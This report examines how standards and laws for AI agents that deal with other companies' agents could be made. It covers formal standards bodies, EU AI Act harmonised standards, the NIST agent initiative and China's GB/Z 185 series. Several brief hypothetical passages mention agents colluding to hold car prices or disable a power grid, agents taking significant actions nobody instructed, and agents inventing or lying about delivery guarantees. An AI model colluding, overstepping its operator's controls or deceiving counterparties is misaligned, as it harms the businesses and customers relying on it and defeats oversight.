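X.509, a formal standard from OSI's era, is still essential to the internet. The ITU's predecessor published it in 1988, and it defines a digital certificate that ties a name to a cryptographic key. When the car buyer opens her bank's website, her browser uses such a certificate to check that it has reached the bank.

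The committee wrote X.509 for a worldwide electronic directory that never caught on. The certificates spread in the 1990s because browser makers needed them for secure shopping, and the IETF then wrote a narrower version that specified which of X.509's many options to use on the internet. Browser makers also enforce the rules for certificates. In 2011, after attackers obtained false certificates from the Dutch company DigiNotar, browser makers stopped trusting its certificates, a penalty the ITU could not have imposed, and the company was bankrupt within weeks.

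Formal bodies can also build working software while they write a standard. The ITU, ISO and IEC jointly developed the H.264 video format, published in 2003, and their engineers tested proposed techniques in shared software before accepting them. H.264 became one of the most widely used video formats. OSI's failure is therefore a better argument against untested specifications than against formal bodies.

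### Ratifying what others have drafted

These bodies could most easily avoid OSI's mistake by approving protocols that already work. The Agentic AI Foundation could submit A2A for an enquiry vote. If it passed, governments could cite it as a standard, and developers could keep their existing software.

This arrangement has two drawbacks. An ISO copy of MCP from before the July 2026 revision would already be out of date, much like the W3C's snapshots of HTML. The more serious drawback is for legitimacy, because countries would vote after the main choices had been made, and rejecting a protocol that millions of people use would achieve little. The vote could then give international approval to eight companies' decisions without giving anyone else much influence over them.

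Ratification therefore suits small, stable parts, such as the format of a signed log entry or the fields in a price quote. National bodies and consumer groups should join before anyone starts drafting the meaning of "agree". They could define more than one meaning, with one term for "will try to deliver by Friday" and another for "will deliver by Friday or pay". Traders have long chosen in the same way among the International Chamber of Commerce's Incoterms, short codes that state who pays for shipping and who bears the loss if goods are damaged on the way. The IETF or A2A's developers could turn the agent terms into messages and test them with real agents before the final vote.

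### How the formal bodies do on the five tests

ISO and IEC have a stronger claim to legitimacy than any group of developers, because countries vote under published rules and can appeal. According to ISO, SC 42 also gives Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation access to its documents, though neither can vote. An ordinary car buyer would find the process much harder to follow than the IETF's, because ISO sells most of its standards and the ITU restricts many working papers to members.

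The bodies differ in speed more than their reputation suggests. Two Chinese institutes proposed F.748.93 on 22 September 2025, according to the ITU's *Proposed new work item on Technical Requirements for AI Agent Interoperability* (2025). The ITU first expected to finish in December 2027 but approved it after 11 months. An ISO standard on the usual 36-month track would take more than three times as long. A2A also took about 11 months to go from launch to a stable version, but by then its developers had working software, whereas somebody still has to turn the ITU's requirements into a protocol.

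Equal votes make ISO harder for one company to capture, but a few members can still do most of the drafting. The four named supporters of F.748.93 were Ant Group, Huawei, Alibaba and ZTE, all Chinese. Chinese companies, a Chinese research academy and Nigeria also supported the ITU's study of networks for agents. An American chairs SC 42 until the end of 2027, and ANSI runs its secretariat. None of this proves capture, since the people who volunteer usually write the first draft, but rival companies that stay away leave the choices to others.

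The formal bodies' membership gives them the widest geopolitical reach of the candidates considered so far, but there is little sign yet that products are adopting their standards. No American AI developer was among the named supporters of F.748.93.

The formal bodies also have almost no power to enforce their standards. The ITU sets standards but doesn't enforce them (The Next Web, 2026). ISO leaves certification to independent auditors, who can withdraw a certificate but can't fine a courier or compensate a shop. A regulator could add those penalties by writing a standard into law, and the EU has a procedure for giving standards legal effect.

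## Could EU law turn a technical standard into a rule for agents?

EU product laws usually set broad "essential requirements", for example that toys must not injure children, and leave the details to technical standards. The EU has used this method since 1985 and now applies it to AI. It could do the same for agents, but a standard only fills in the details of what a law already requires. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, does not require an agent to keep its promises to another company's agent.

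### How a voluntary standard gets legal force

The European Commission, the EU's executive, described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the EU's ombudsman. Once a law exists or has been proposed, the Commission asks a recognised European standards body to write standards that match the law's requirements. For AI, it asked CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their experts write the text, and Commission officials attend the meetings as non-voting observers.

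The Commission then checks the finished standard against the law. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. From then on, regulators must presume that a product that follows this harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

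A company may ignore the standard, but it must then prove that its own method satisfies a requirement as vague as "an appropriate level of accuracy". Suppose that following the standard costs €100,000, while the company's own method costs €70,000. The company would have to spend another €60,000 on testers and lawyers to prove that its method is good enough, and a regulator might still disagree. Most companies would follow the standard. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI applications, calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the AI Act.

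An existing international standard doesn't automatically qualify. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, as a way to meet the AI Act's rule on quality management. It found that "risk" means different things in the standard and the Act, and that the two have different aims.

The Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, and no suitable harmonised standard is expected soon (AI Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 41 Common specifications*). Following these specifications brings the same presumption of conformity, and a company that departs from them must justify its own method as at least equivalent. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use this power for the AI Act, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

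### The AI Act's late standards

Article 40 of the AI Act applies the presumption to high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components of some regulated products. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do a wide range of tasks.

The Commission has requested standards only for high-risk systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the Commission made the request in May 2023 and wanted the standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC's joint AI committee, JTC 21, missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025.

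The two organisations then took emergency measures that let them publish a draft without the usual final vote if it does well in the public enquiry, in which anyone can comment. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they would then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus.

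JTC 21's first standard for the Act, EN 18286, followed in July 2026. The Commission's citation of the standard took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was almost three and a half years after the original request. The other requested standards were still in development that month.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a standard for how a company governs and documents the development of its AI systems. A developer could follow the whole standard and still sell an agent that breaks its promises.

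The European Union postponed the high-risk duties in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and gave late standards as one reason. The duties had been due to start in August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

### What already applies to agents

No request, draft standard or guideline appears to cover dealings between agents from different developers. The Commission's request covers subjects like risk management, data, logging, human oversight and accuracy. JTC 21 also could not easily have added the subject itself. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the standards bodies froze proposals outside the Commission's request until they had dealt with the public enquiry.

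The AI Act applies to individual agents. *EU AI Act FAQ* quotes an answer, apparently from the Commission, that the Act's definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents". But the Act doesn't class most everyday bargaining as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants will have to meet the high-risk requirements from December 2027, while one that sells cars or delivers parcels normally won't.

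Article 15 comes closest to a rule on how high-risk agents deal with other agents. It requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. JTC 21 could therefore write tests in which a recruiter's agent has to cope with confusing messages from an applicant's agent. The tests would not cover a recruiter's agent that deliberately misleads the applicant's agent about the salary, because that is not an error of this kind.

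Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems, regulators would assess AI systems with a combined purpose as a whole. This should stop an employer from splitting a hiring system into several agents and calling each one harmless. This approach fits the shop and the courier poorly, because their agents belong to different companies, which want different things from the deal.

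The rules for general-purpose models are already enforceable. All developers of these models must document them, and those with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers can use a code of practice from July 2025 to show that they comply with these rules. According to Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, the code includes collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies that developers should evaluate. It also lists techniques for creating safe ecosystems of agents as examples of safeguards, but doesn't require every developer to use them.

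The code comes closer to the problem than anything JTC 21 has published, but it focuses on much larger harms. Every signatory with an advanced model must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer might therefore test whether its agents would collude to disable a power grid, but the code gives it little reason to test whether three dealerships' agents would keep the price of a sedan at $33,000.

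The code also carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard, because following it doesn't create a presumption of conformity. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It could do so without a new law, and could ask for a common way to test whether models from different developers collude. Since the legal duty concerns systemic risks, such a standard could cover a coordinated attack on banks but probably not minor failures such as a late parcel.

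Other EU laws apply to parts of a deal. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Maran, Gealy and Bisconti, 2026) links specific agent actions to the laws they trigger, including those on data protection, cybersecurity and product liability. For instance, data protection law could give a European car buyer a claim if her assistant passed on her budget without a lawful reason. The AI Act's transparency rules are less useful here. They require an AI system that talks directly to a person to make clear that it is AI, but the dealership's agent talks to her assistant.

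Different authorities can also share supervision. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises AI systems built by the same corporate group as the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most others. If a shop uses an agent that OpenAI built on its own model, and a courier has built an agent on the same model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI and a national authority would supervise the courier. Both authorities might have to investigate if the two agents disagreed about what they had promised.

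### The requirement that is missing

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity with the Act only to the extent that the standard covers the Act's requirements. Even if JTC 21 wrote an excellent definition of "agree", the Act has no requirement that the Commission could attach it to. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, would first have to pass such a requirement.

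The table compares the one standard that has completed the procedure with a hypothetical rule on price quotes.

| Step | Quality management | Price quotes |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | Article 17 requires developers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system | A new article requires sellers to honour their agents' quotes until they expire |
| **Request** | May 2023, revised in June 2025 | The Commission asks for a standard on quotes |
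| **Drafting** | CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 in July 2026 | A committee specifies the expiry time, the log and the tests |
| **Citation** | October 2026 | The Commission checks and cites the standard |
| **Result** | Developers have a recognised way to comply with Article 17 | A seller whose agent follows the standard is presumed to comply |

Quotes suit this procedure because they are easy to test. Under the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards, wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and others should be able to reproduce the tests. A tester can accept a quote one minute before it expires and see whether the seller honours it. A requirement to "bargain in good faith" would probably fail the checklist.

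In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg propose shifting oversight to the "orchestration layer", where agents interact and new risks of misalignment appear. This is a good idea when one company coordinates all the agents, because a regulator then knows whom to hold responsible. The shop and the courier have no shared coordinator, so a law for their case would have to place duties on each business and specify which records both must keep.

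### Who writes the details of the law?

Private drafting has become controversial because of two judgments by the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued a supplier over rock fill that had swollen and cracked a youth centre in Dublin. A harmonised standard covered the fill. The Court ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law even though private bodies write them, partly because the Commission initiates and monitors the work.

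The Court also ruled that the presumption of conformity did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the fill was fit for sale under Irish sales law. The same could apply to agents. If the courier's agent followed a cited standard and the box arrived on Monday, the shop might still win a claim for breach of contract.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits challenged the Commission's refusal to give them free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission had refused partly to protect the standards bodies' copyright and sales. The Court ruled that the public interest in reading the law, including these standards, outweighed that concern.

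In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the ombudsman that the public could not see the minutes of the JTC 21 working groups drafting AI standards or find out whom the experts worked for. The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, and that the 2024 ruling therefore doesn't cover drafts and minutes. It added that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially.

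The ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that she found no maladministration and that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

The Commission's distinction between drafts and law may be legally sound, but it helps people least during drafting, when they could still change the result. A car buyer could comment on a draft during the public enquiry without knowing which companies had shaped it. Under the emergency procedure, her objection might be deferred to the next version while the current one took effect.

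Legislators could reduce the problem by making the contentious choices themselves. If a law required only that agents "deal fairly", a private committee would in effect decide whether the shop or the courier pays for a late delivery. The committee could concentrate on how agents record the promise and the delivery if the law stated who pays.

### Would companies follow an EU rule elsewhere?

The AI Act can apply to an American or Chinese company if it sells AI systems in the EU or, in some cases, if its systems' output is used there. Such a company can follow an EU rule everywhere or only in its European business. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules through global companies. She argues that the effect depends partly on how hard it is for a company to treat Europe separately.

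After the EU required new phones to have USB-C charging ports, Apple changed its iPhones worldwide, since making two versions of the hardware would have been expensive. But when EU law required Apple to allow other companies' browser engines, it kept its restrictions in most other countries.

Companies could often limit a rule about agents' conduct to the EU as easily as they could the browser rule. Suppose a company's agents make 100 million deals a year, 20 million of them in the EU, and honouring quotes costs it an average of €0.50 per deal. Applying the rule to the other 80 million deals would cost another €40 million a year. If the company could maintain a separate EU setting for €2 million, it would probably do that.

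Message formats are more likely to spread, because a seller's agent that deals with customers in Paris and Chicago is simpler to run with one format for quotes. Training might spread too. If a developer has to train a model to be more honest to comply, selling that model everywhere may be cheaper than maintaining a less honest one for other markets. A business outside the EU could still instruct its agent to withdraw quotes whenever the law allowed it.

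### The European route on the five tests

EU law has a stronger claim to legitimacy than the developers' groups or the standards bodies if elected legislators decide the important questions. The car buyer can vote for a member of the European Parliament and take a company to court. She has much less influence if the law uses vague words and leaves a committee to define them.

The procedure is slow. The first AI Act standard took more than three times as long to go from request to citation as A2A took to reach a stable version. A rule for agents would also need a new law before the presumption could take effect. The Commission can save some time by requesting standards while legislators are still debating, as it did with the AI Act. If the law contained only stable requirements, a change in A2A's message format wouldn't make it obsolete.

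The Commission's review gives some protection against capture, since a company that dominated the drafting would still need officials to accept the standard. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 and, in February 2025, found problems in JTC 21's drafts, which suggests that it doesn't simply approve what it receives. But its officials check standards against the law, so they may have no grounds to reject one that favours couriers over shops if the law doesn't address this.

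Developers from rival countries have to follow the same EU rules if they want European customers, without their governments having to agree on anything. But the rules wouldn't affect two agents that make a deal entirely within the US or China, unless their developers chose to apply them there too.

The EU's main advantage is its power to enforce compliance. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the largest fine for most breaches of the AI Act is €300 million. If the company's agents gained €20 each time they broke a promise, and broke a million promises, the expected fine would exceed the €20 million gain as long as the chance of being caught was above one in 15. But the Commission has only begun to use its new powers over general-purpose models. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic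 about safety incidents.

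## What are the US and Chinese governments doing about agent standards?

The US has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, and the agency that leads its work on agent standards can't fine anyone. China published seven national documents on connecting agents in June 2026 and plans to make some of them compulsory. Both governments have started with how an agent proves who it is and whom it acts for. Neither appears to have written a standard on whether agents keep their promises to one another.

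### The American tradition

Companies and professional associations write most American technical standards. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use these standards instead of writing their own, unless using them would be unlawful or impractical. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, supports standards development by providing measurements and research and hosting meetings.

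At an AI summit in India in February 2026, the acting director of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) illustrated this approach with brake lights. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he said that the industry had agreed on the shade of red with help from NIST's experts, and that the government had not imposed it. He didn't mention that federal safety rules have required red brake lights on new cars since the late 1960s, so carmakers must use red even if the industry chose the colour.

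### NIST's agent initiative

CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three pillars:

- industry-led standards, with American leadership in international standards bodies
- open-source protocols that their own communities develop and maintain
- research on agent security and identity

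According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines to inform the industry's work. The National Science Foundation funds work on the security of open-source projects, including agent protocols. NIST also develops security evaluations that customers can use to compare products. A shop might learn from them how easily an attacker could hijack a courier's agent, but not how often the courier delivers late.

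NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on agent identity by 2 April. CAISI also planned meetings from April with people in education, healthcare and finance. Its acting director suggested that hospitals might be avoiding agents because they can't check how agents handle personal information. He didn't know whether this was a real obstacle, but said CAISI could develop a test if it was. Such a test would measure agents' conduct, and could also help the car buyer, whose assistant might reveal her budget.

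The most concrete plan concerns identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project on how organisations can identify agents, limit their access, link them to the people they act for and record what they do. They asked how to make logs tamper-proof and how to tie each action to a person's authorisation so that nobody can deny it later. The shop and the courier would need answers to both questions in a dispute.

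But the project would start with agents inside a single organisation, such as those that manage staff calendars or deploy software. Booth and colleagues left agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work, so the shop would get little help dealing with an unfamiliar courier's agent. They planned to consider MCP and five standards for identity and access, but did not list A2A.

### What NIST has delivered

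By early December 2026, NIST had published questions, plans and advice, but apparently no standard for agents.

| Month in 2026 | Official output | Status |
|---|---|---|
| January | Questions about agent security | Request for information |
| February | Paper on agent identity | Draft for comment |
| August | Common mistakes with agents' identities | Blog post |
| September | Protecting access tokens | Final guidelines, not specific to agents |
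| October | Handling incidents in training and testing | Voluntary practices |
| October | Design tenets for agent identity | Blog post |

NIST's *Back to the Future*, the August post, draws on comments about the identity paper. It warns people against sharing their passwords with agents, because a business may then be unable to tell the customer from her agent. Each agent should instead have its own identifier and credentials, tied to its user. The post also says that people who receive too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without thinking. Even an accurate log could therefore show that the car buyer approved a deal she never considered.

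In September NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on access tokens, the digital passes that let software into a service. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a series on agent identity the following month.

In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It covers agents that breach their operator's controls by taking significant actions nobody instructed them to take. An agent that promises everyone Friday delivery because its courier company ordered it to would not be covered, since it is following instructions.

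Company blogs have sometimes made NIST's plans sound firmer than they are. WorkOS, which sells login software, wrote that NIST planned to turn the identity paper into a hands-on demonstration with reference implementations. Booth and colleagues had left open whether a demonstration or some other output would be best. By August NIST was calling the work a project, but listed its outputs as blog posts, an online resource hub and publications. In October Bucknall and colleagues credited the initiative with only the identity paper and the request about security.

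### What four developers said in India

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI joined the US officials on the panel in India. Anthropic's representative said that MCP lets customers change AI companies without rebuilding their systems. Google DeepMind's representative compared A2A to a digital clipboard that one agent shares with another. Google and OpenAI have each released a protocol for agents that shop and pay, and OpenAI's representative admitted that he didn't know whether the two competed. A government convener could help sort out this kind of overlap.

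xAI's representative said that agents ultimately serve users and organisations, not the developers of their models. This is reassuring for the car buyer but doesn't settle what her assistant and the dealership's agent owe each other, since each serves a different user.

Anthropic's representative also wanted independent ratings for AI systems, like the fuel economy and crash safety ratings for cars. US federal law requires carmakers to display those ratings on new cars. Ratings for agents would probably need a similar law, because a developer with a poor score has little reason to advertise it.

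All four companies on the panel favoured open standards. This is fairly weak evidence of what they would accept in a dispute, because the White House organised the panel and all four gain if foreign customers can easily build on American products.

### Federal bills and existing contract law

Congress is considering three stronger measures, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). Each would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December. Senator Schiff, who also co-wrote the antitrust proposal, has a proposal that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The other two are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

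None of the three appears to set rules for bargains between agents, though the liability provision comes closest. If the courier's agent invented a delivery guarantee on its own, the shop might be able to sue the model's developer. The shop's case against the developer would be weaker if the courier had told the agent to lie.

Courts can already hold the courier itself to a promise its agent made. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which lets two programs form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. China's e-commerce law of 2018 binds businesses to contracts that their automated systems make. In either country, the shop would still have to prove what the agents agreed to, and few shops would go to court over a $30 loss.

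### China's levels of standards

Chinese standards differ in who issues them and whether companies must follow them.

| Type | Issuer | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
| National standard (GB) | National standards authorities | Yes |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | National standards authorities | Not by itself |
| National guidance document (GB/Z) | National standards authorities | No |
| Industry standard | The ministry responsible for the sector | Normally not |
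| Group standard | Associations and alliances | Only for those that agree to follow it |

A law or contract can also make a voluntary standard binding, as in the US.

Group standards can appear quickly. 中关村智慧城市产业技术创新战略联盟, an alliance that works on smart cities, published *智能体构建技术要求* on 12 June 2026. The standard sets technical requirements for building agents and took effect the next day.

The Chinese government has wanted more AI standards since at least 2024, when an official guide called for at least 50 new national and industry standards by 2026, and for Chinese participation in at least 20 international ones. The guide's stated goal was to seize the AI industry's opportunities for development, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

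On 8 May 2026, China's cyberspace regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry issued guidelines specifically for agents (Xinhua, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*, 2026). According to a translation in the newsletter Sinocism, the guidelines call for wider use of a domestic Agent Interconnection Protocol (AIP). They also support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, and tools that detect and block "non-compliant agent behavior". "Non-compliant" here probably refers to breaking official rules, not breaking a promise to another company's agent.

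### The seven national documents

China's market regulator announced the GB/Z 185-2026 series on connecting agents on 26 June. PlusStd's catalogue entry *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates the part on identity codes to 22 May. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains how the parts fit together.

Suppose the shop and the courier follow the whole series. The courier registers its agent with an identity provider, which verifies the agent, assigns it a unique code and issues credentials. The courier then publishes a description of what its agent can do. The shop's agent finds the description through a discovery service, and the two agents check each other's identities. They can then work together directly or in a larger group, and use outside tools through a common format. If something goes wrong, the provider can suspend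 or revoke the courier's code.

This overlaps with much of MCP and A2A but has a stricter identity check. The codes could make it harder for a dishonest courier to start again under a new name, if the registry links each code to a company and keeps a record of past revocations. A central registry might also give the authorities detailed information about who deals with whom.

None of the series is mandatory yet. Zhu Meina, an official at the market regulator, said guidance documents can accommodate several technical approaches and leave room for trial and error, according to 证券时报's *智能体互联“国标”发布 将统一身份认证、全程追溯*. The regulator intends to make the identity-code standards mandatory later. SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, reports in *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) that pilot tests will come first.

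Zhu also said that officials were speeding up work on standards for auditing agents and for trade between agents. The trade standard could be the first official Chinese text on the terms of agents' deals, but it may instead cover payments and the sale of agents' services. SESEC notes that it is unclear whether either standard will be mandatory.

### The Agent Network Protocol and CAICT

Some Chinese work on agents began outside government. The developer Gaowei Chang started the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) as an open-source project. ANP is one of the five protocols that Kang and Diponegoro examined.

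ANP handles identity differently from the national series. The courier publishes a public cryptographic key in an identity document on its own website. Its agent signs each request, and the shop's agent fetches the key to check the signature. The agents can then negotiate in ordinary language which message format to use. No central registry has to approve either agent, but a courier could escape a bad reputation by buying a new web address.

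Chang also takes part in the W3C community group on agent protocols. According to a W3C presentation, the group's scope includes letting agents discover one another, negotiate roles and start or end a collaboration. This description leaves open what an agent owes its partners if it quits partway through.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, also writes agent standards. GMT8 Press' *China Institute of Information and Communications Standards initiates the development of standards* (2026) reports that in March CAICT began a series of standards for agents that act as assistants. CAICT had already worked on standards for agents that develop, test and maintain software. A different institute under the same ministry led the work on GB/Z 185, so more than one Chinese government institute is developing agent standards.

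### Two governments compared

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Research and advice on agent security and identity | Architecture, identity, descriptions, discovery, interaction and tool use |
| **Drafters** | Companies and open-source projects, with NIST as convener | A state institute with companies and universities |
| **Route to adoption** | Market demand, sometimes helped by federal purchasing | Pilots and official promotion, with mandatory identity codes planned |
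| **Intended export** | American AI products and open protocols | Chinese standards for connecting agents |

A White House adviser argued in India that open protocols had spread the internet around the world and made Silicon Valley rich. He wanted developers in India and Kenya to build on American AI and sell their products back to American companies. China's authorities want to export their standards. 第一财经's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) reports that they have released GB/Z 185 in English, plan Russian and Arabic versions, and hope to promote it in South-East Asia. SESEC expects China to take its protocols to the formal international bodies. Researchers from Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences have already posted a related IETF draft, *Intent-based Agent Interconnection Protocol at Agent Gateway* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

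In both the US and China, companies and the government each have a role in writing the rules for AI agents.

The US government spends roughly $750 billion a year on contracts, which gives it a lot of influence over companies that want its business. In 1977 it published an encryption standard for federal agencies, and banks around the world later adopted it. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. That order concerns how models behave, so agencies could presumably also require agents that honour their quotes. A developer that makes $50 million a year from federal contracts would accept such a rule if complying cost $5 million, even without the threat of a fine. But it could still sell less reliable agents to everyone else. Federal buyers also failed to establish the OSI networking standards in the 1990s, so purchasing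 power works best when good products already exist.

Chinese companies also took an active part in this work. *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (马, 2026) reports that a state institute and more than 80 other organisations launched a joint initiative on agent protocols in 2025. Huawei and the software company Inspur were among 27 organisations in the first group of pilots that December. Inspur also helped draft the national series and said it had turned its own experience into clauses. The drafters built a prototype to test the main functions, a step that OSI's committees had skipped.

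Some of these companies may have joined because they expected the codes to become compulsory, so their participation doesn't prove enthusiasm. Their products are better evidence of their views. Huawei and Tencent have both chosen to work with A2A, even though the industry ministry considers A2A and MCP inadequate for the industry's needs.

### Strengths and weaknesses of national regulators

A regulator has a strong claim to make rules for a country's citizens if voters can replace the legislators who gave it power and courts can overturn its decisions. Before a US agency makes a binding rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, consider the public's comments and explain its choice, so the car buyer could take part. The drafters of GB/Z 185 received more than 600 comments, but Chinese citizens can't vote the government out, and the Communist Party controls the courts. Foreigners whose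 agents must follow either country's rules can't vote there.

Governments can move quickly on standards. China took about 11 months from the joint initiative to the published series, roughly the time A2A took to reach a stable version. It saved time by starting with voluntary guidance, and the mandatory codes will take longer. In the US, ten months after NIST published its identity paper, the project's main results were two blog posts.

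Both companies and politicians could capture CAISI. Its acting director called it industry's "front door" to the government, and it has research or testing agreements with some of the developers on the panel in India. Shops and car buyers don't have the same access. CAISI was the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration gave it a new name and mission in June 2025. By October 2026 NIST was using another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently for the same organisation. A company that builds its products around such a body's advice can't be sure that the next administration will stand by that advice.

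A national regulator's reach depends mainly on how much foreign companies want access to its market. SESEC warns that every agent operating in China may soon need an identifier that meets Chinese standards. Two agents making a deal in Texas could ignore that requirement, but an American shop's agent that buys from a Chinese supplier might have to comply.

Regulators' greatest strength is the power to punish companies that never agreed to a rule. NIST lacks this power, but the Federal Trade Commission can already act against deceptive business practices, whether a salesman or an AI agent makes the false claim. The commission would probably not pursue a single late parcel. It would have a much stronger case if reliable logs showed that a courier's agent had promised Friday delivery to 10,000 customers when the courier had enough vans for only 2,000.

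## Will agent protocols split along geopolitical lines?

Suppose a shop in Texas sends its agent to buy 500 lamps from a factory in Shenzhen. Even after shipping, the shop would save $600 compared with buying from an American supplier. Politics could hinder this deal through incompatible formats, lack of trust or legal restrictions.

In a format split, two businesses' agents use incompatible message formats, so a shop's agent can't read a factory's offer. In a trust split, the agents can read each other's messages but rely on different identity systems, so neither can verify who the other is. In a legal split, the technology works but a law forbids the businesses from dealing with each other.

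A gateway, a program that translates between two protocols, can solve most of the problems caused by a format split. It can convert a price and a delivery date from one format to the other, and a single gateway can serve thousands of businesses. Translation is hard only where one format lacks something the other has. For instance, if the factory's format had a field for a binding promise, A2A would have no standard place for the gateway to put that promise.

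A gateway can't fix a split over whose identities to trust. A digital signature depends on the exact text of a message, so translating the message invalidates the signature. The gateway can pass on the original as well, but that helps only if the shop trusts the Chinese registry that issued the factory's identity. If the gateway signs the translation itself, the shop has to trust the gateway's operator instead. To fix the split, the registries would need to agree to accept each other's identities. Countries already do this with electronic passports by sharing the certificates that border officers need to check the signatures on foreign passports.

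A gateway can't lift a legal ban either. If the US Treasury has sanctioned the factory, American businesses generally may not deal with it, and a gateway operator that carried the order might break the law too. The Commerce Department's Entity List is narrower. It mainly restricts what companies may send to a listed firm, so the shop could still buy lamps from one.

The table follows the order through each kind of split, assuming that the other two problems are absent.

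| Step | Format split | Trust split | Legal split (sanctions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the factory | Works through a gateway | May fail if the directory serves only registered agents | Works |
| Read its offer | Works through a gateway | Works if the factory's agent answers strangers | Works |
| Verify the factory | Works if the gateway passes on the original signed message | Fails | Works, and reveals that the factory is under sanctions |
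| Agree and pay | Works if both formats can express the terms | Possible but risky | Illegal |
| Prove a broken promise | Works if both sides keep the original messages | Difficult | No lawful deal to enforce |

Under China's GB/Z 185 series, two agents must authenticate each other before any interaction, according to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. A factory's agent that followed this strictly wouldn't quote a price to an American agent without a recognised identity.

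If a gateway charged $20, the shop would still save $580. In a trust split, it could pay someone $300 to check the factory by hand and still save $300. But an order of 50 lamps would save only $60, less than the check would cost. A trust split therefore hurts small buyers most, since a large retailer can check a factory once and order from it for years.

### WAPI, 3G and New IP

In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use its own security standard, WAPI, instead of Wi-Fi's built-in security. Foreign manufacturers could get the secret encryption method only by working with Chinese companies that the government had chosen. After American protests, China postponed the requirement indefinitely in April 2004. It then took WAPI to ISO and IEC, whose members rejected it in 2006 in favour of an IEEE standard. But WAPI survived in China. The first iPhones officially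 sold there, in 2009, had no Wi-Fi, and the 2010 version supported both Wi-Fi and WAPI.

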